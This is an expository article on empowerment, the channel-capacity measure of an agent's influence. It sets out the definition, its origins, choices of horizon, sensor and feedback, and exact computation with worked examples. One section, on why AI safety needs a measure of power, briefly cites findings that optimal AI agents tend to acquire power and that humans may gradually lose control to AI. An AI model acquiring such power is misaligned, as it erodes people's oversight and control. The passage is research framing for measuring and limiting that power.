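# Empowerment as a measure of an agent's power: how it is defined, computed, read and used

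## What empowerment is and where it came from

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much influence an agent could have on what happens next. It comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to describe how much information a telephone line or radio link can carry. Empowerment treats the world as such a line, with the agent's actions as the input and a later state of the world as the output. The score is zero if every action leads to the same result, and it rises as different actions reliably lead to more different results. The calculation uses no goal or reward, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in two 2005 papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. They meant it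 as a motive for animals and artificial creatures. Researchers who study the risks of AI have since adopted it as one way to measure power.

### Actions, results and bits

In this literature, an agent is anything that acts on a world and senses some of the results, such as an animal, a robot or a person at a keyboard. At each time step the agent takes an action, which together with the current state of the world determines the next state or its probabilities. The agent then senses part of the new state and may use what it senses to choose its next action. This cycle is called the perception-action loop.

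Suppose a person sets a two-way switch by tossing a coin, and a lamp follows the switch every time. An observer who sees only the lamp can tell exactly where the switch is. The two positions were equally likely, so the observer learns one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. Mutual information generalizes this count to the average number of bits we learn about one variable by observing another. If the person puts the switch up three times out of four, the lamp provides only 0.81 bits about it, because the observer could already have guessed its position fairly well. If someone cuts the wire, the lamp no longer depends on the switch, and the mutual information is zero.

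Mutual information therefore depends on both how the lamp responds to the switch and how often the person uses each position. The lamp's response is the channel, a table giving the probability of each result for each action. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can give, so it depends only on the channel. For the reliable lamp, the capacity is 1 bit, reached when the person uses each position half the time. It is still 1 bit if the person leaves the switch up three times out of four. If a loose contact puts the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten, the capacity falls to about 0.53 bits.

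Mutual information and capacity differ in a second way that matters for measuring influence. Mutual information is symmetric, so we learn as much about the switch from the lamp as about the lamp from the switch. It can also arise without any influence. If someone draws the curtains every day at dusk, at about the time the street lamps come on, the curtains and lamps will have high mutual information even though the curtains do nothing to the lamps. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity presupposes complete control over the input. Applying it to an agent requires the probabilities of results when somebody sets the action from outside. If somebody drew the curtains at random hours, for instance, the curtains' apparent influence on the street lamps would disappear.

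### The definition

Write $s$ for the present state, $A$ for the agent's action and $S'$ for what its sensor shows afterwards. Empowerment at $s$ is the capacity of the channel from $A$ to $S'$:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

where

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = \sum_{a,\,s'} p(a)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_{b} p(b)\, p(s' \mid s, b)}.$$

The fraction compares the probability of a result after one particular action with its average probability over all possible actions. If the two are equal, we learn nothing about the action from the result, and the logarithm is zero.

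A single action often reveals little of interest, so the usual version covers $n$ steps. The input is then a sequence of actions $(A_t, \ldots, A_{t+n-1})$, and the output is the sensor reading $S_{t+n}$ at the end. Whoever computes the score has to choose $n$, which is called the horizon. In the 2005 papers the sequences are open-loop, meaning the agent fixes all its actions in advance. Each sequence can then be treated as a single action, so the formula stays the same.

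The phrase "at $s$" matters because pooling states can hide an agent's control. Suppose the switch is wired in reverse in half the rooms of a building. A person in any one room controls the lamp completely, which is 1 bit. If all the rooms are pooled into one table, "up" leads to light half the time and so does "down", which is 0 bits. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) therefore separates the state-dependent score from a general one that lumps the states together, and notes that the general score can be zero even when the average of the state-dependent scores is not.

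### Three cases

In the first case, Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same result, as far as it can perceive. Every row of the channel is the same, so every logarithm is zero and the empowerment is zero, no matter how many actions the agent has.

Suppose the agent has $k$ actions, each leading with certainty to its own distinct result. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty about the result, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the result before the action is known. This is largest when all $k$ results are equally likely, when it equals $\log_2 k$ bits, or 1 bit for two results, 2 for four and 3 for eight. Without noise, empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can reach. The first of the 2005 papers works this out for an agent on an infinite square grid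 that can step to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put. In $n$ steps it can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells. For five steps this is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, although there are 3,125 five-step sequences, because many sequences end in the same cell and extra routes to a cell do not raise empowerment.

The third case again has $k$ actions and $k$ possible results, but each action leads to all $k$ results with equal probability. Someone who saw only the results could not tell this case from the second if the agent in the second case chose each action with equal probability. But empowerment here is 0 bits, because the rows of the channel are identical. Subtracting this noise is the main thing the formula adds to a plain count of options.

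Most real situations lie between the last two cases. Suppose four buttons and four lamps are arranged in a ring, and each button lights either its own lamp or the next one round, with equal chance. If a person presses all four buttons equally often, the lamps show 2 bits of variety, of which 1 bit is noise. The remaining 1 bit is also the capacity, the same as for two reliable buttons.

### What the agent could do

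The probing distribution is the set of action probabilities that achieves the capacity. It does not describe how the agent behaves. In the ring of lamps, pressing all four buttons equally often achieves the capacity, but so does pressing only the first and third equally often, since those two never light the same lamp. Neither distribution predicts which button a person who wants the second lamp would press.

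*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) explains empowerment by removing the agent's controller, the part that decides, and studying the "empty shell" that is left. Empowerment is a property of this shell, a body with certain actuators and sensors in a certain place, so it measures what the agent is capable of doing. Someone who stays at home because the door is locked behaves the same as someone who stays because they like it there, but the second person has more empowerment. A measure computed from their actual movements would miss the difference.

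Both 2005 papers left some room for confusion by remarking that the maximizing distribution can be interpreted as the actions an agent should follow to get the most information into its sensor. That is correct, but hardly anyone wants an agent to act this way. In the ring of lamps, it would press buttons at random forever. Salge and colleagues state explicitly that the distribution that achieves the capacity differs from the one that governs an agent driven by empowerment. Such an agent computes the score of the states it could move to and heads for a high one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) extends the point to people, treating the maximizing behaviour in the formula as a way to score a state, not as a model of what the human in that state will do.

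### Influence the agent can perceive

The channel's output is the agent's own sensor, so empowerment combines influence on the world with the ability to perceive that influence. If either is missing, the capacity is zero. Salge and colleagues compare this to two notions from control theory, controllability (whether the inputs can steer the system) and observability (whether the system's state can be determined from its outputs), which empowerment combines into one number.

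Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the perceptual half with a neurosurgeon, who may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. They also consider turning the page of a book with the left hand or with the right. The two actions produce the same reading on a sensor that registers only the visible page, but different readings if the sensor also registers the feel of the hands.

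The original definition of empowerment counts only control that the agent can detect through its sensors. This is reasonable in a theory of what motivates an animal, since an animal can hardly seek out control that it cannot detect. It is less obviously right for judging someone's power from outside. A person whose letters change many lives but who never hears back has no empowerment over the recipients under the original definition, though most of us would still say the person had influence. Later work often replaces the sensor with the full state of the world, so the number measures the agent's control over the world whether or not the agent can perceive it.

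### The motives behind it

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv started from the problem that anyone who builds an adaptive system has to specify which situations are better than others. Engineers usually do this with a utility function, a formula that assigns each situation a value. They write one by hand for each task, and each new body or environment needs another. Animals face a related problem, because natural selection gives feedback mostly through death, which is slow and sparse feedback for a small population in a world where a single mistake can be fatal. The three conjectured that there might be a utility function that is both local (computable from the agent's immediate situation) and universal (the same formula for every species and body), and that organisms that followed it would survive more often.

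Their second paper lists some goods that creatures pursue: sugar around a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee, money in a person's bank account. Each is specific to its owner, but all of them give the owner more options. The paper describes the same pattern in the board game Othello, where players made a breakthrough in strategy when they discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Its advice is "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Counting moves is a crude way to measure options, however, because several moves may lead to the same result and one move may have several possible results. Channel capacity accounts for both.

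Empowerment resembles some older ideas. The 2005 papers draw on the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals see a place in terms of what they can perceive and do there. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, add forerunners that the first papers do not mention, including the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, whose rule they quote as "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". They also cite Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, from which they take the idea that people learn to avoid situations where their actions have no effect or random effects, and that being stuck in such situations can harm their mental health. Both kinds of situation score 0 bits in the cases above. Von Foerster's rule fits empowerment a little less closely because, read literally, it counts choices that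 have no effect, so it would favour a remote control with fifty dead buttons over one with two working buttons.

It is not yet clear how much of this is true of living things. Salge and colleagues split the biological claim into two hypotheses: that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximizing empowerment, and that evolution tends to raise the empowerment of the organisms it produces. Their third hypothesis is that the same drive helps artificial agents across many tasks. They say that no work up to 2013 was conclusive for any of the three.

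### First uses as a drive

Researchers first maximized empowerment by changing an agent's body, specifically its sensor. In the second paper of 2005, an agent lives on a grid around a source that emits a signal, and it can stay put or move one cell at a time. Its sensor consists of up to 20 sampling points and registers which of them receives the strongest signal. Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design layouts of these points, with four-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty per point as the measure of fitness. Near the source, evolution produced clusters of points that captured roughly where the agent was. Far away, it produced layouts that captured only the direction of the source. The best sensor for an agent starting at the source gave 4.32 bits of empowerment, which is $\log_2 20$, the maximum for any sensor with twenty possible readings.

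Three years later the same authors used the score to steer behaviour in a standard control theory exercise. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a track, and a controller can push the cart left or right with a fixed force. An engineer would normally give the controller the task of keeping the pole upright. This controller instead looked one step ahead, computed the ten-step empowerment of the states that each push would lead to, and chose the push with the higher expected score. This kept the pole up because empowerment is higher near the vertical, where different series of pushes leave the pole at many different angles. Beyond a critical angle the pole falls whatever the cart does, and the score drops to zero.

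The paper considers the objection that somebody might want the pole to fall to the right, in which case empowerment recommends the wrong thing. It replies that an upright pole is easy to drop to the right and a fallen one is hard to raise, so a highly empowered state is a good place to wait until one has a goal. This seems a sound argument about where to start, but it does not help once the goal has arrived, because an agent that kept maximizing empowerment would never let the pole drop. Salge and colleagues concede that an empowerment-maximizing algorithm will not seek out the state someone wants if that state is not a highly empowered one.

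### Why AI safety wants a measure of power

People who work on AI risk need to measure the power of both AI systems and humans. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues' finding that optimal agents tend to acquire power across a wide range of objectives, and recognising a system that is amassing power requires some way to tell how much it has. Humans, meanwhile, may gradually lose control through many small transfers to AI systems. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI agents should work to increase human power, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a similar hypothesis. Both start from a person's ability to reach a variety of goals, and their measures differ from channel capacity. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in real conversations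 with AI assistants, defines it by outcomes, such as whether people's value judgments and actions are authentically their own, and allows that it can happen to someone whose underlying capacities are intact. Empowerment measures only what a person could do, so it would not detect that kind of loss.

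## Deciding which actions, outcomes and time span to count

To compute someone's empowerment, we first have to decide which actions to count, how far ahead to look and which outcomes to tell apart. Different choices give different channels, and so different scores for the same person in the same room. Researchers have also changed the formula, for instance to let the agent react to what it senses. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) say that there are many versions of motivation related to empowerment, and that how they relate to each other is unknown. Small examples show some of these relations, and also that "6 bits of empowerment" means very little unless we know the channel.

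### Actions

Over $n$ steps, an agent with $k$ actions has $k^n$ sequences to choose from, so its open-loop empowerment cannot exceed $n \log_2 k$ bits. Three presses on a pair of buttons give at most 3 bits, however much depends on them. Adding an action never lowers the score, because the maximization can give it a probability of zero. Listing useless actions is therefore fairly harmless, but listing actions the agent could not really choose is worse because they can raise the score.

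Suppose a safe opens to one four-digit code out of 10,000 and a person gets one try. For this particular safe, the right code opens the door and every other code leaves it shut, so the channel from codes to the door has a capacity of 1 bit, whether or not the person knows the code. If we instead average over all the safes the person considers possible, someone with no idea of the code has a capacity of 0 bits, because every code has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of working. Someone who has narrowed it down to two equally likely codes has 0.32 bits.

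Salge and colleagues describe the general pattern. Let $K$ be whatever the agent can recognise about its situation and $R$ the full state of the world. Then

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R),$$

where the first score assumes no knowledge of the state and the other two are averages over situations. An evaluator who uses the full state therefore credits people with knowledge they may lack. A high score for someone who is plainly stuck is a sign of this mistake.

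The level at which actions are described also affects the score. If an evaluator lists keystrokes for one computer program and menu commands for another, the scores will differ partly because the lists do, so a comparison needs the same kind of action for both programs. The list may also exclude actions that use too much of a resource. For example, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) caps the expected energy.

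### Horizon

In this example, two people can each step to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put. One stands at the centre of a closed 3-by-3 room. The other stands at the dead end of a three-cell corridor that opens onto the middle of one side of a 10-by-10 hall. There is no noise, so each person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells they can reach.

| Horizon | Centre of the closed room | Dead end of the corridor |
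|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 2 cells, 1 bit |
| 5 steps | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 12 cells, 3.58 bits |
| 25 steps | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 103 cells, 6.69 bits |

At one step the person in the sealed room has more empowerment than the other person, but by five steps they have less. The one-step ranking is the right one for judging who can better dodge an incoming ball, and the five-step ranking is the right one for judging who is a prisoner. One-step scores alone would be badly misleading about imprisonment, because the centre of the sealed room scores exactly as much as a spot in an open field.

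But a longer horizon can also hide differences between cells. At 25 steps, every cell of the corridor and the hall scores 6.69 bits, because a person can reach all the others in time from any of them. The score still distinguishes the hall from the sealed room, but it no longer distinguishes the dead end from the middle of the hall. The same thing happens in the 10 by 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues used in 2005. With five steps, scores range from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cells to 5.52 in the best connected. With 100 steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits.

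Some evidence suggests that a short horizon can substitute for a long one. In the maze, cells with high five-step scores also tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells, including those far beyond five steps. This relation did not hold in a later grid world when a box that the agent could push lay beyond the horizon. Salge and colleagues suspect that the relation requires a fairly uniform world, but say that nobody has worked out the conditions. Computing the score at several horizons is a practical way to check whether the ranking changes. It also helps to state how long a step lasts, since 25 steps may be half a minute or a month.

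### Sensor and resolution

Klyubin and colleagues showed how much empowerment depends on the agent's sensor by computing five-step empowerment on a grid with a box at the centre. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor registered the box's position. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, every cell had the same score, as if there were no box. When the sensor did register the box, scores rose near it, because two routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. The agent could affect the world in the same ways in both cases, but the second sensor registered more of those effects, so more of them counted towards the score.

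A box that the agent could not push blocked its movement, which lowered the scores around the box by the same amount whether or not the agent sensed it. Adding a variable to the sensor changes the score only if the agent's actions affect that variable or if it helps to tell those actions apart.

If the sensor registers every action the agent has taken, each action sequence gives a different reading, and the score equals its maximum, $n \log_2 k$, in every state. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings who know everything and can do everything, and so find no place better than another. A sensor with too few possible readings has a similar effect, because the score also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible readings. When every state scores close to one of these two limits, the scores mainly reflect the list of actions or the sensor, and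 the evaluator learns little about the agent's situation.

Resolution also affects the empowerment value directly. Suppose a person can push a slider to any point on a one-metre track. A sensor that reads to the nearest centimetre distinguishes about 100 positions, or 6.6 bits. One that reads to the nearest millimetre distinguishes about 1,000, or 10 bits, although the person's hand is no steadier. If there is no noise, each further tenfold refinement adds another 3.3 bits, with no upper limit. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask researchers to state a resolution or noise model and keep it fixed across the systems they compare.

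Observation empowerment measures an agent's influence over what its own sensor reads, while state empowerment measures its influence over the full state of the world. If the sensor reading depends only on the final state, state empowerment is always at least as high as observation empowerment. State empowerment counts every detail in the model, however trivial, but nothing the model leaves out. If the model omits what other people want, for example, state empowerment won't include the agent's influence over those wants.

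### The final state or the whole course of events

The original definition uses only the last reading. This fits questions about where someone can get to, but it misses temporary effects. If a heater switches itself off after an hour, a person who can turn it on has no influence on whether it is running two hours later. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead count the whole trajectory, meaning the series of states along the way. This also matches how they define goals, some of which, such as never entering a certain room, concern the whole course of events.

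Counting whole trajectories instead of endpoints gives much higher scores. In 25 steps, a person who starts at the centre of the sealed 3 by 3 room can end in only nine cells, but can take about 550 trillion different routes, counting pauses. The endpoint score is 3.17 bits, while the whole-trajectory score is 49 bits out of a possible 58. A prisoner pacing a cell does control all those details, but few people would call that much power. If a whole-trajectory score grows almost in proportion to the horizon wherever the person is, it is probably measuring the freedom to make inconsequential movements.

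Another proposal counts possible paths regardless of how much the agent controls them. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) suggest that animals try to fill the space of possible paths. Their agents maximize a weighted sum of the unpredictability of future actions and of the states that follow. In the paper's grid world with food, an agent maximizing five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart with a pole, an agent maximizing three-step empowerment again kept the pole nearly upright. The path-filling agents moved through much more of the grid and swung the pole about.

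This may well be a better account of play, but it has a serious defect as a measure of control because it doesn't subtract noise. In one test, every action in a certain room moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents spent more time in that room as the weight on unpredictable states increased, although more far-sighted agents spent less time there. If that weight is zero, the measure still favours places with more actions available, even when the extra actions lead to nothing new.

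### Reacting on the way

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to an agent, which then picks left or right. On heads the agent lands in the cell it picked, and on tails it lands in the other. The final reading shows only the cell. If the agent has to fix its pick before the toss, each pick leads to each cell half the time, so open-loop endpoint empowerment is 0 bits. But an agent that looks at the coin before picking can always land in the cell it wants.

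Zero is the right answer if the agent must choose before the toss, but more often an agent can watch and react, and then zero is wrong. One way to correct this is to treat each rule for reacting as a single input to the channel. The coin game has four rules: always pick left, always pick right, pick whatever leads to the left cell, and pick whatever leads to the right cell. The last two reliably lead to different cells, so the capacity is 1 bit. This method quickly becomes laborious, because two picks and ten possible readings already give 1,024 rules.

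The more common repair uses directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback. For actions $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ and observations $O_1, \ldots, O_n$ it is

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term measures how much information the actions so far give about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations already gave. Ordinary mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which way the information went. If an agent sees a coin and presses a matching button that does nothing, its actions and observations share 1 bit, but the directed information from actions to observations is 0, because the whole bit went from the world to the agent. Massey and Massey later proved that mutual information always equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed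 information from earlier observations to actions.

Capdepuy applied this to empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes his version, in which the agent may use any policy that reacts to what it has observed, and the score is the largest directed information such a policy can produce. The coin game then scores 1 bit, because once we know the coin, the pick determines the cell. The score is higher partly because the output includes both the coin and the cell. Even an agent that picks without looking would produce 1 bit, since an observer who saw both could work out the pick.

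Directed information counts an effect only at the first observation that reveals it, which matters when we want to count actions in one period and results in another. Massey's formula requires both sequences to start together and have the same length. Abel and colleagues extend it to any two stretches of time, but their version still excludes what earlier observations have shown. Suppose a person flips a switch today and can see its position, and nobody touches it again. The flip counts as 1 bit for today and 0 bits for a window that covers only next year. An endpoint score for next year would be the full 1 bit, which seems closer to what we mean by lasting power.

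Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the closed-loop, whole-trajectory form:

$$\mathfrak{E}_h(s) = \max_{\pi_h} \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{h,1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1}),$$

where $h$ is the human, the first state $S_0$ is $s$, and $\pi_h$ ranges over all policies that may depend on the past. This score is never lower than the open-loop or endpoint scores for the same world. They call it the most generous choice, and they report it in bits for the whole window of $T$ steps.

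Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, keep the endpoint and add the feedback differently. Their score is

$$\mathfrak{E}_{PR}(s_0) = \max_{\pi} I(S_{T+1};\, S_1, \ldots, S_T, A_0, \ldots, A_T \mid s_0),$$

the information that the actions and the intermediate readings together give about the final reading. It equals open-loop empowerment in a world without noise. In 2013 Salge and Polani had expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. The new paper looks for places where it makes a large one.

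The main example is a bridge three cells long, with water on both sides and a large open area at the far end. At each step, wind may move the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and an agent that falls in the water can do nothing more. Open-loop empowerment decreases towards the middle of the bridge, because many fixed sequences of moves end in the water. An agent that always moves towards higher scores therefore stays on the near side. Process empowerment rises steadily along the bridge, because an agent that notices it has drifted can step back. In a second test, set in a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle, an agent following either score got past the obstacle when there was no noise. When a fifth of the moves were random, only an agent following process empowerment did.

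These results are good evidence that feedback matters for a drive. But as a measure of control, the new score counts too much, as Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge, because it includes the influence of the intermediate readings as well as the actions. Suppose the agent's actions do nothing, and someone tosses a coin and leaves it on a table where the agent can see it. The first sight of the coin predicts the second, so process empowerment is 1 bit, although directed information is 0. On the windy bridge, the gap between the two scores widens as noise increases, and some of it may be due to drift that the agent observes but does not cause. The paper describes a purer version that excludes the influence of the intermediate readings, but the algorithm for process empowerment does not carry over directly to it.

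### What everyone else is doing

Other agents are part of the channel. Suppose a human $h$ shares a world with a robot $r$, and both act at each step. The next state depends on both actions, but the human's channel has room for only one input. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore average over what the robot does:

$$p_{\pi_r}(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r).$$

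For each human action, we average the results over the robot's possible actions, weighting each by the probability $\pi_r(a_r \mid s)$ that the robot takes it in state $s$. The human's empowerment is the capacity of the resulting channel, so it depends on the robot's policy.

Suppose a person can control a lamp only by asking a robot to turn it on or off. If the robot always obeys, the person has 1 bit of empowerment. If it does the opposite one time in ten, the person has 0.53 bits, as with the loose contact in the earlier lamp. If it does the opposite half the time, the person has 0 bits. The person's body and the house are the same in all three cases. A robot that always did the opposite would leave the person with 1 bit, because its behaviour would be perfectly predictable.

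Other agents also react, so the effect of their policies on empowerment depends on the horizon. Suppose a tenant can paint a wall any of four colours and the landlord repaints it white every night. The tenant's influence on the wall is 2 bits if we look in the evening and 0 bits if we look the next morning. When each agent is trying to raise its own empowerment, neither policy is fixed. Salge and colleagues report that Capdepuy found some situations that resembled zero-sum games, where one agent could gain only at the other's expense, and others where both agents ended up with high empowerment.

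When empowerment is computed by averaging over another agent's actions under a fixed policy, the score doesn't show how much it depends on that policy staying the same. For example, a prisoner whose guard never locks the door scores the same as someone with no guard, although the guard could lock it tomorrow. An evaluator can address this by computing the score under several policies the guard might adopt and reporting both the lowest and the expected score. This is particularly worthwhile when the other agent is an AI system whose developer may change its behaviour with an update.

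### What a reported score must state

Takahashi and Hayashi propose a checklist for anyone who reports control per unit of energy. A similar list for empowerment would include:

- the actions, and what the agent knows about the present state when it chooses among them;
- the horizon in steps, and how long a step lasts;
- the sensor and its resolution or noise, and whether it is the agent's own or the full state of the model;
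- whether the output is the final reading or the whole trajectory;
- whether the agent can react on the way and, if so, which closed-loop formula applies;
- the policy assumed for every other agent;
- the unit, and whether the score covers the whole horizon or a single step (the windy-bridge maps are in nats, each worth 1.44 bits);
- whether the number is exact, an estimate or a bound.

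## Computing empowerment exactly in small and linear systems

Once we have chosen the actions, the horizon and the sensor, the channel is a table of probabilities whose capacity we can calculate. The calculation can be exact when the table is small enough to write out. It can also be exact when the sensor readings respond linearly to the actions and the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), because a formula then replaces the table. Many physical systems fit neither description, but researchers often treat a short stretch of their motion as linear.

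### Counting states

Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce. Keeping a list of reachable states is a much quicker way to count them than running through every action sequence and noting where it ends. We start with the present state, apply each action to every state on the list, keep the distinct results as the new list, and repeat this once per step. For 25 steps on the open grid described earlier, this takes about 52,000 look-ups, whereas there are about $3 \times 10^{17}$ sequences. The final list has 1,301 cells, which gives an empowerment of 10.35 bits.

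We can strike out a state only if it matches another in full, even when the sensor shows only part of it. Suppose the sensor registers the agent's cell but not a box that the agent can push. Two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places, one of which may block a doorway. If we merged the routes because their readings match, we might keep only the state with the blocked doorway and miss the cells beyond it. The list therefore has to hold full states until the last step, when we count how many different readings they give.

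This shortcut fails when there is noise, because we then need the full maximization over action probabilities.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published the same method for this maximization in 1972. It starts from a guess at the probing distribution and, in each round, improves it by moving probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the average. We write $p(a)$ for the current probability of action $a$, which may be a whole sequence of actions.

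1. Give every action the same probability. Other starting points also work, but an action that starts at zero stays at zero.
2. Compute the average probability of each result, $q(s') = \sum_b p(b)\, p(s' \mid s, b)$.
3. For each action, compute how far its results depart from that average:

$$D(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)}{q(s')}.$$

4. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $2^{D(a)}$, then divide by the total, $z = \sum_a p(a)\, 2^{D(a)}$, so that the new probabilities add up to one.
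5. Return to step 2, and stop when the two ends of the following inequality are close enough together:

$$\log_2 z \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s) \;\le\; \max_a D(a).$$

$D(a)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution of the action's results from the average distribution, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Averaging $D(a)$ over the actions, weighted by $p(a)$, gives the mutual information for the current guess.

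To see why the upper bound holds, take any other action probabilities $r(a)$, and let $r(s')$ be the average results they produce. A little rearranging gives

$$\sum_a r(a)\, D(a) = I_r + \sum_{s'} r(s') \log_2 \frac{r(s')}{q(s')},$$

where $I_r$ is the mutual information under $r$. The last term is another divergence, so it can't be negative. $I_r$ is therefore no larger than an average of the $D(a)$, and an average can't exceed the largest value. This is true for every $r$, including the best one.

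For the lower bound, let $r$ be the updated probabilities from step 4. The same equation then becomes

$$I_{\text{new}} = \log_2 z + K_{\text{actions}} - K_{\text{results}},$$

where the two $K$ terms are the divergences of the new action and result probabilities from the old ones. Sending two distributions through the same channel can only make them more alike, so $K_{\text{results}}$ is never larger than $K_{\text{actions}}$. The updated guess therefore achieves at least $\log_2 z$ bits, and the capacity is at least as high as anything a guess achieves.

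Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, instead stop the algorithm when the estimate changes by less than a set amount between rounds. This is usually adequate, but the estimate also changes little when the algorithm is converging slowly, and it may still be some way from the capacity. The bounds show how large the error could be, and they require almost no extra computation because the algorithm already computes $z$ and every $D(a)$.

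### A channel with two actions

Suppose action 1 always gives outcome 1, and action 2 gives outcome 2 half the time and outcome 1 otherwise. If the agent takes both actions equally often, outcome 1 has probability 0.75 and outcome 2 has probability 0.25. Then

$$D(1) = \log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} = 0.415, \qquad D(2) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.75} + \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.25} = 0.208,$$

and their average, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information for equal probabilities. The total in step 4 is $z = 1.244$, so the capacity lies between $\log_2 1.244 = 0.315$ bits and 0.415 bits. The first update moves the probabilities to 0.536 and 0.464.

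| Updates made | Probability of action 1 | Probability of action 2 | Mutual information | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.311 | 0.315 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.317 | 0.319 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.320 | 0.321 | 0.359 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.323 |

The probabilities converge to 0.6 and 0.4. At that point outcome 1 has probability 0.8, and both $D(1)$ and $D(2)$ equal $\log_2(5/4)$, or 0.322 bits. The bounds then coincide, so this is the exact capacity. In any finite channel, a distribution over actions achieves capacity exactly when all the actions it uses have the same $D(a)$ and no unused action has a higher one. Action 1 gets the higher probability here because its result is certain, while action 2 adds noise.

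The noise in one of this agent's two actions reduces its empowerment by about two thirds from the 1 bit that counting outcomes would give.

### Why the probabilities have to be the best ones

Equal probabilities came within 0.011 bits of the capacity in the two-action channel, but skipping the optimization can give a value far below the capacity in other cases. Jung and colleagues give an example in which an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same state and one leads to a different state. With equal probabilities, the result is almost always the same, and the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. The capacity is 1 bit. The agent reaches it by taking the action that leads to the different state half the time and any of the others the rest of the time, so the 98 duplicates don't affect the capacity.

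As with the safe, the agent has this 1 bit of control only if it knows which action is the odd one.

Blahut–Arimoto needs a single update here. The odd action starts with probability 0.01 and has $D = \log_2 100$, so step 4 multiplies its probability by 100 before dividing by the total. In every world without noise, the first update likewise makes all the reachable results equally likely. Since $z$ equals the number of these results, the lower bound is the logarithm of that number from the start.

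Long horizons tend to produce lopsided tables of this kind, because many sequences run into the same wall or trap. In another example from the same paper, an agent has two actions in each of three states, one of which is a trap it can't leave. From one of the other states, mutual information with equal probabilities falls from 1 bit at one step to about 0.19 bits at five steps, because more of the sequences end in the trap. The capacity is 1 bit at both horizons, since the agent can still choose between the same two results. An evaluator who used equal probabilities would wrongly conclude that the agent loses most of its control over the longer horizon.

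### The number of action sequences

With $k$ actions and $n$ steps, the table has $k^n$ rows. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5 by 5 grid. The taxi has six actions (four moves, picking up a passenger and dropping one off), and each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. This takes 216 rows for each of 500 states, which is easy to compute, but a ten-step horizon would need 60 million rows per state. Empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was generally higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners, and it rose near a waiting passenger or, with a passenger on board, near the destination.

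Continuous results, such as the angle of a pendulum, require more computation. The sum in $D(a)$ becomes an integral, which usually has no simple formula, so Jung and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw 200 simulated results for each action sequence and compute how likely every sequence was to produce each result. The work therefore grows with the square of the number of sequences. With five actions, scoring a single state takes about 3 million of these likelihood calculations per round for a three-step horizon and about 2 billion for a five-step horizon.

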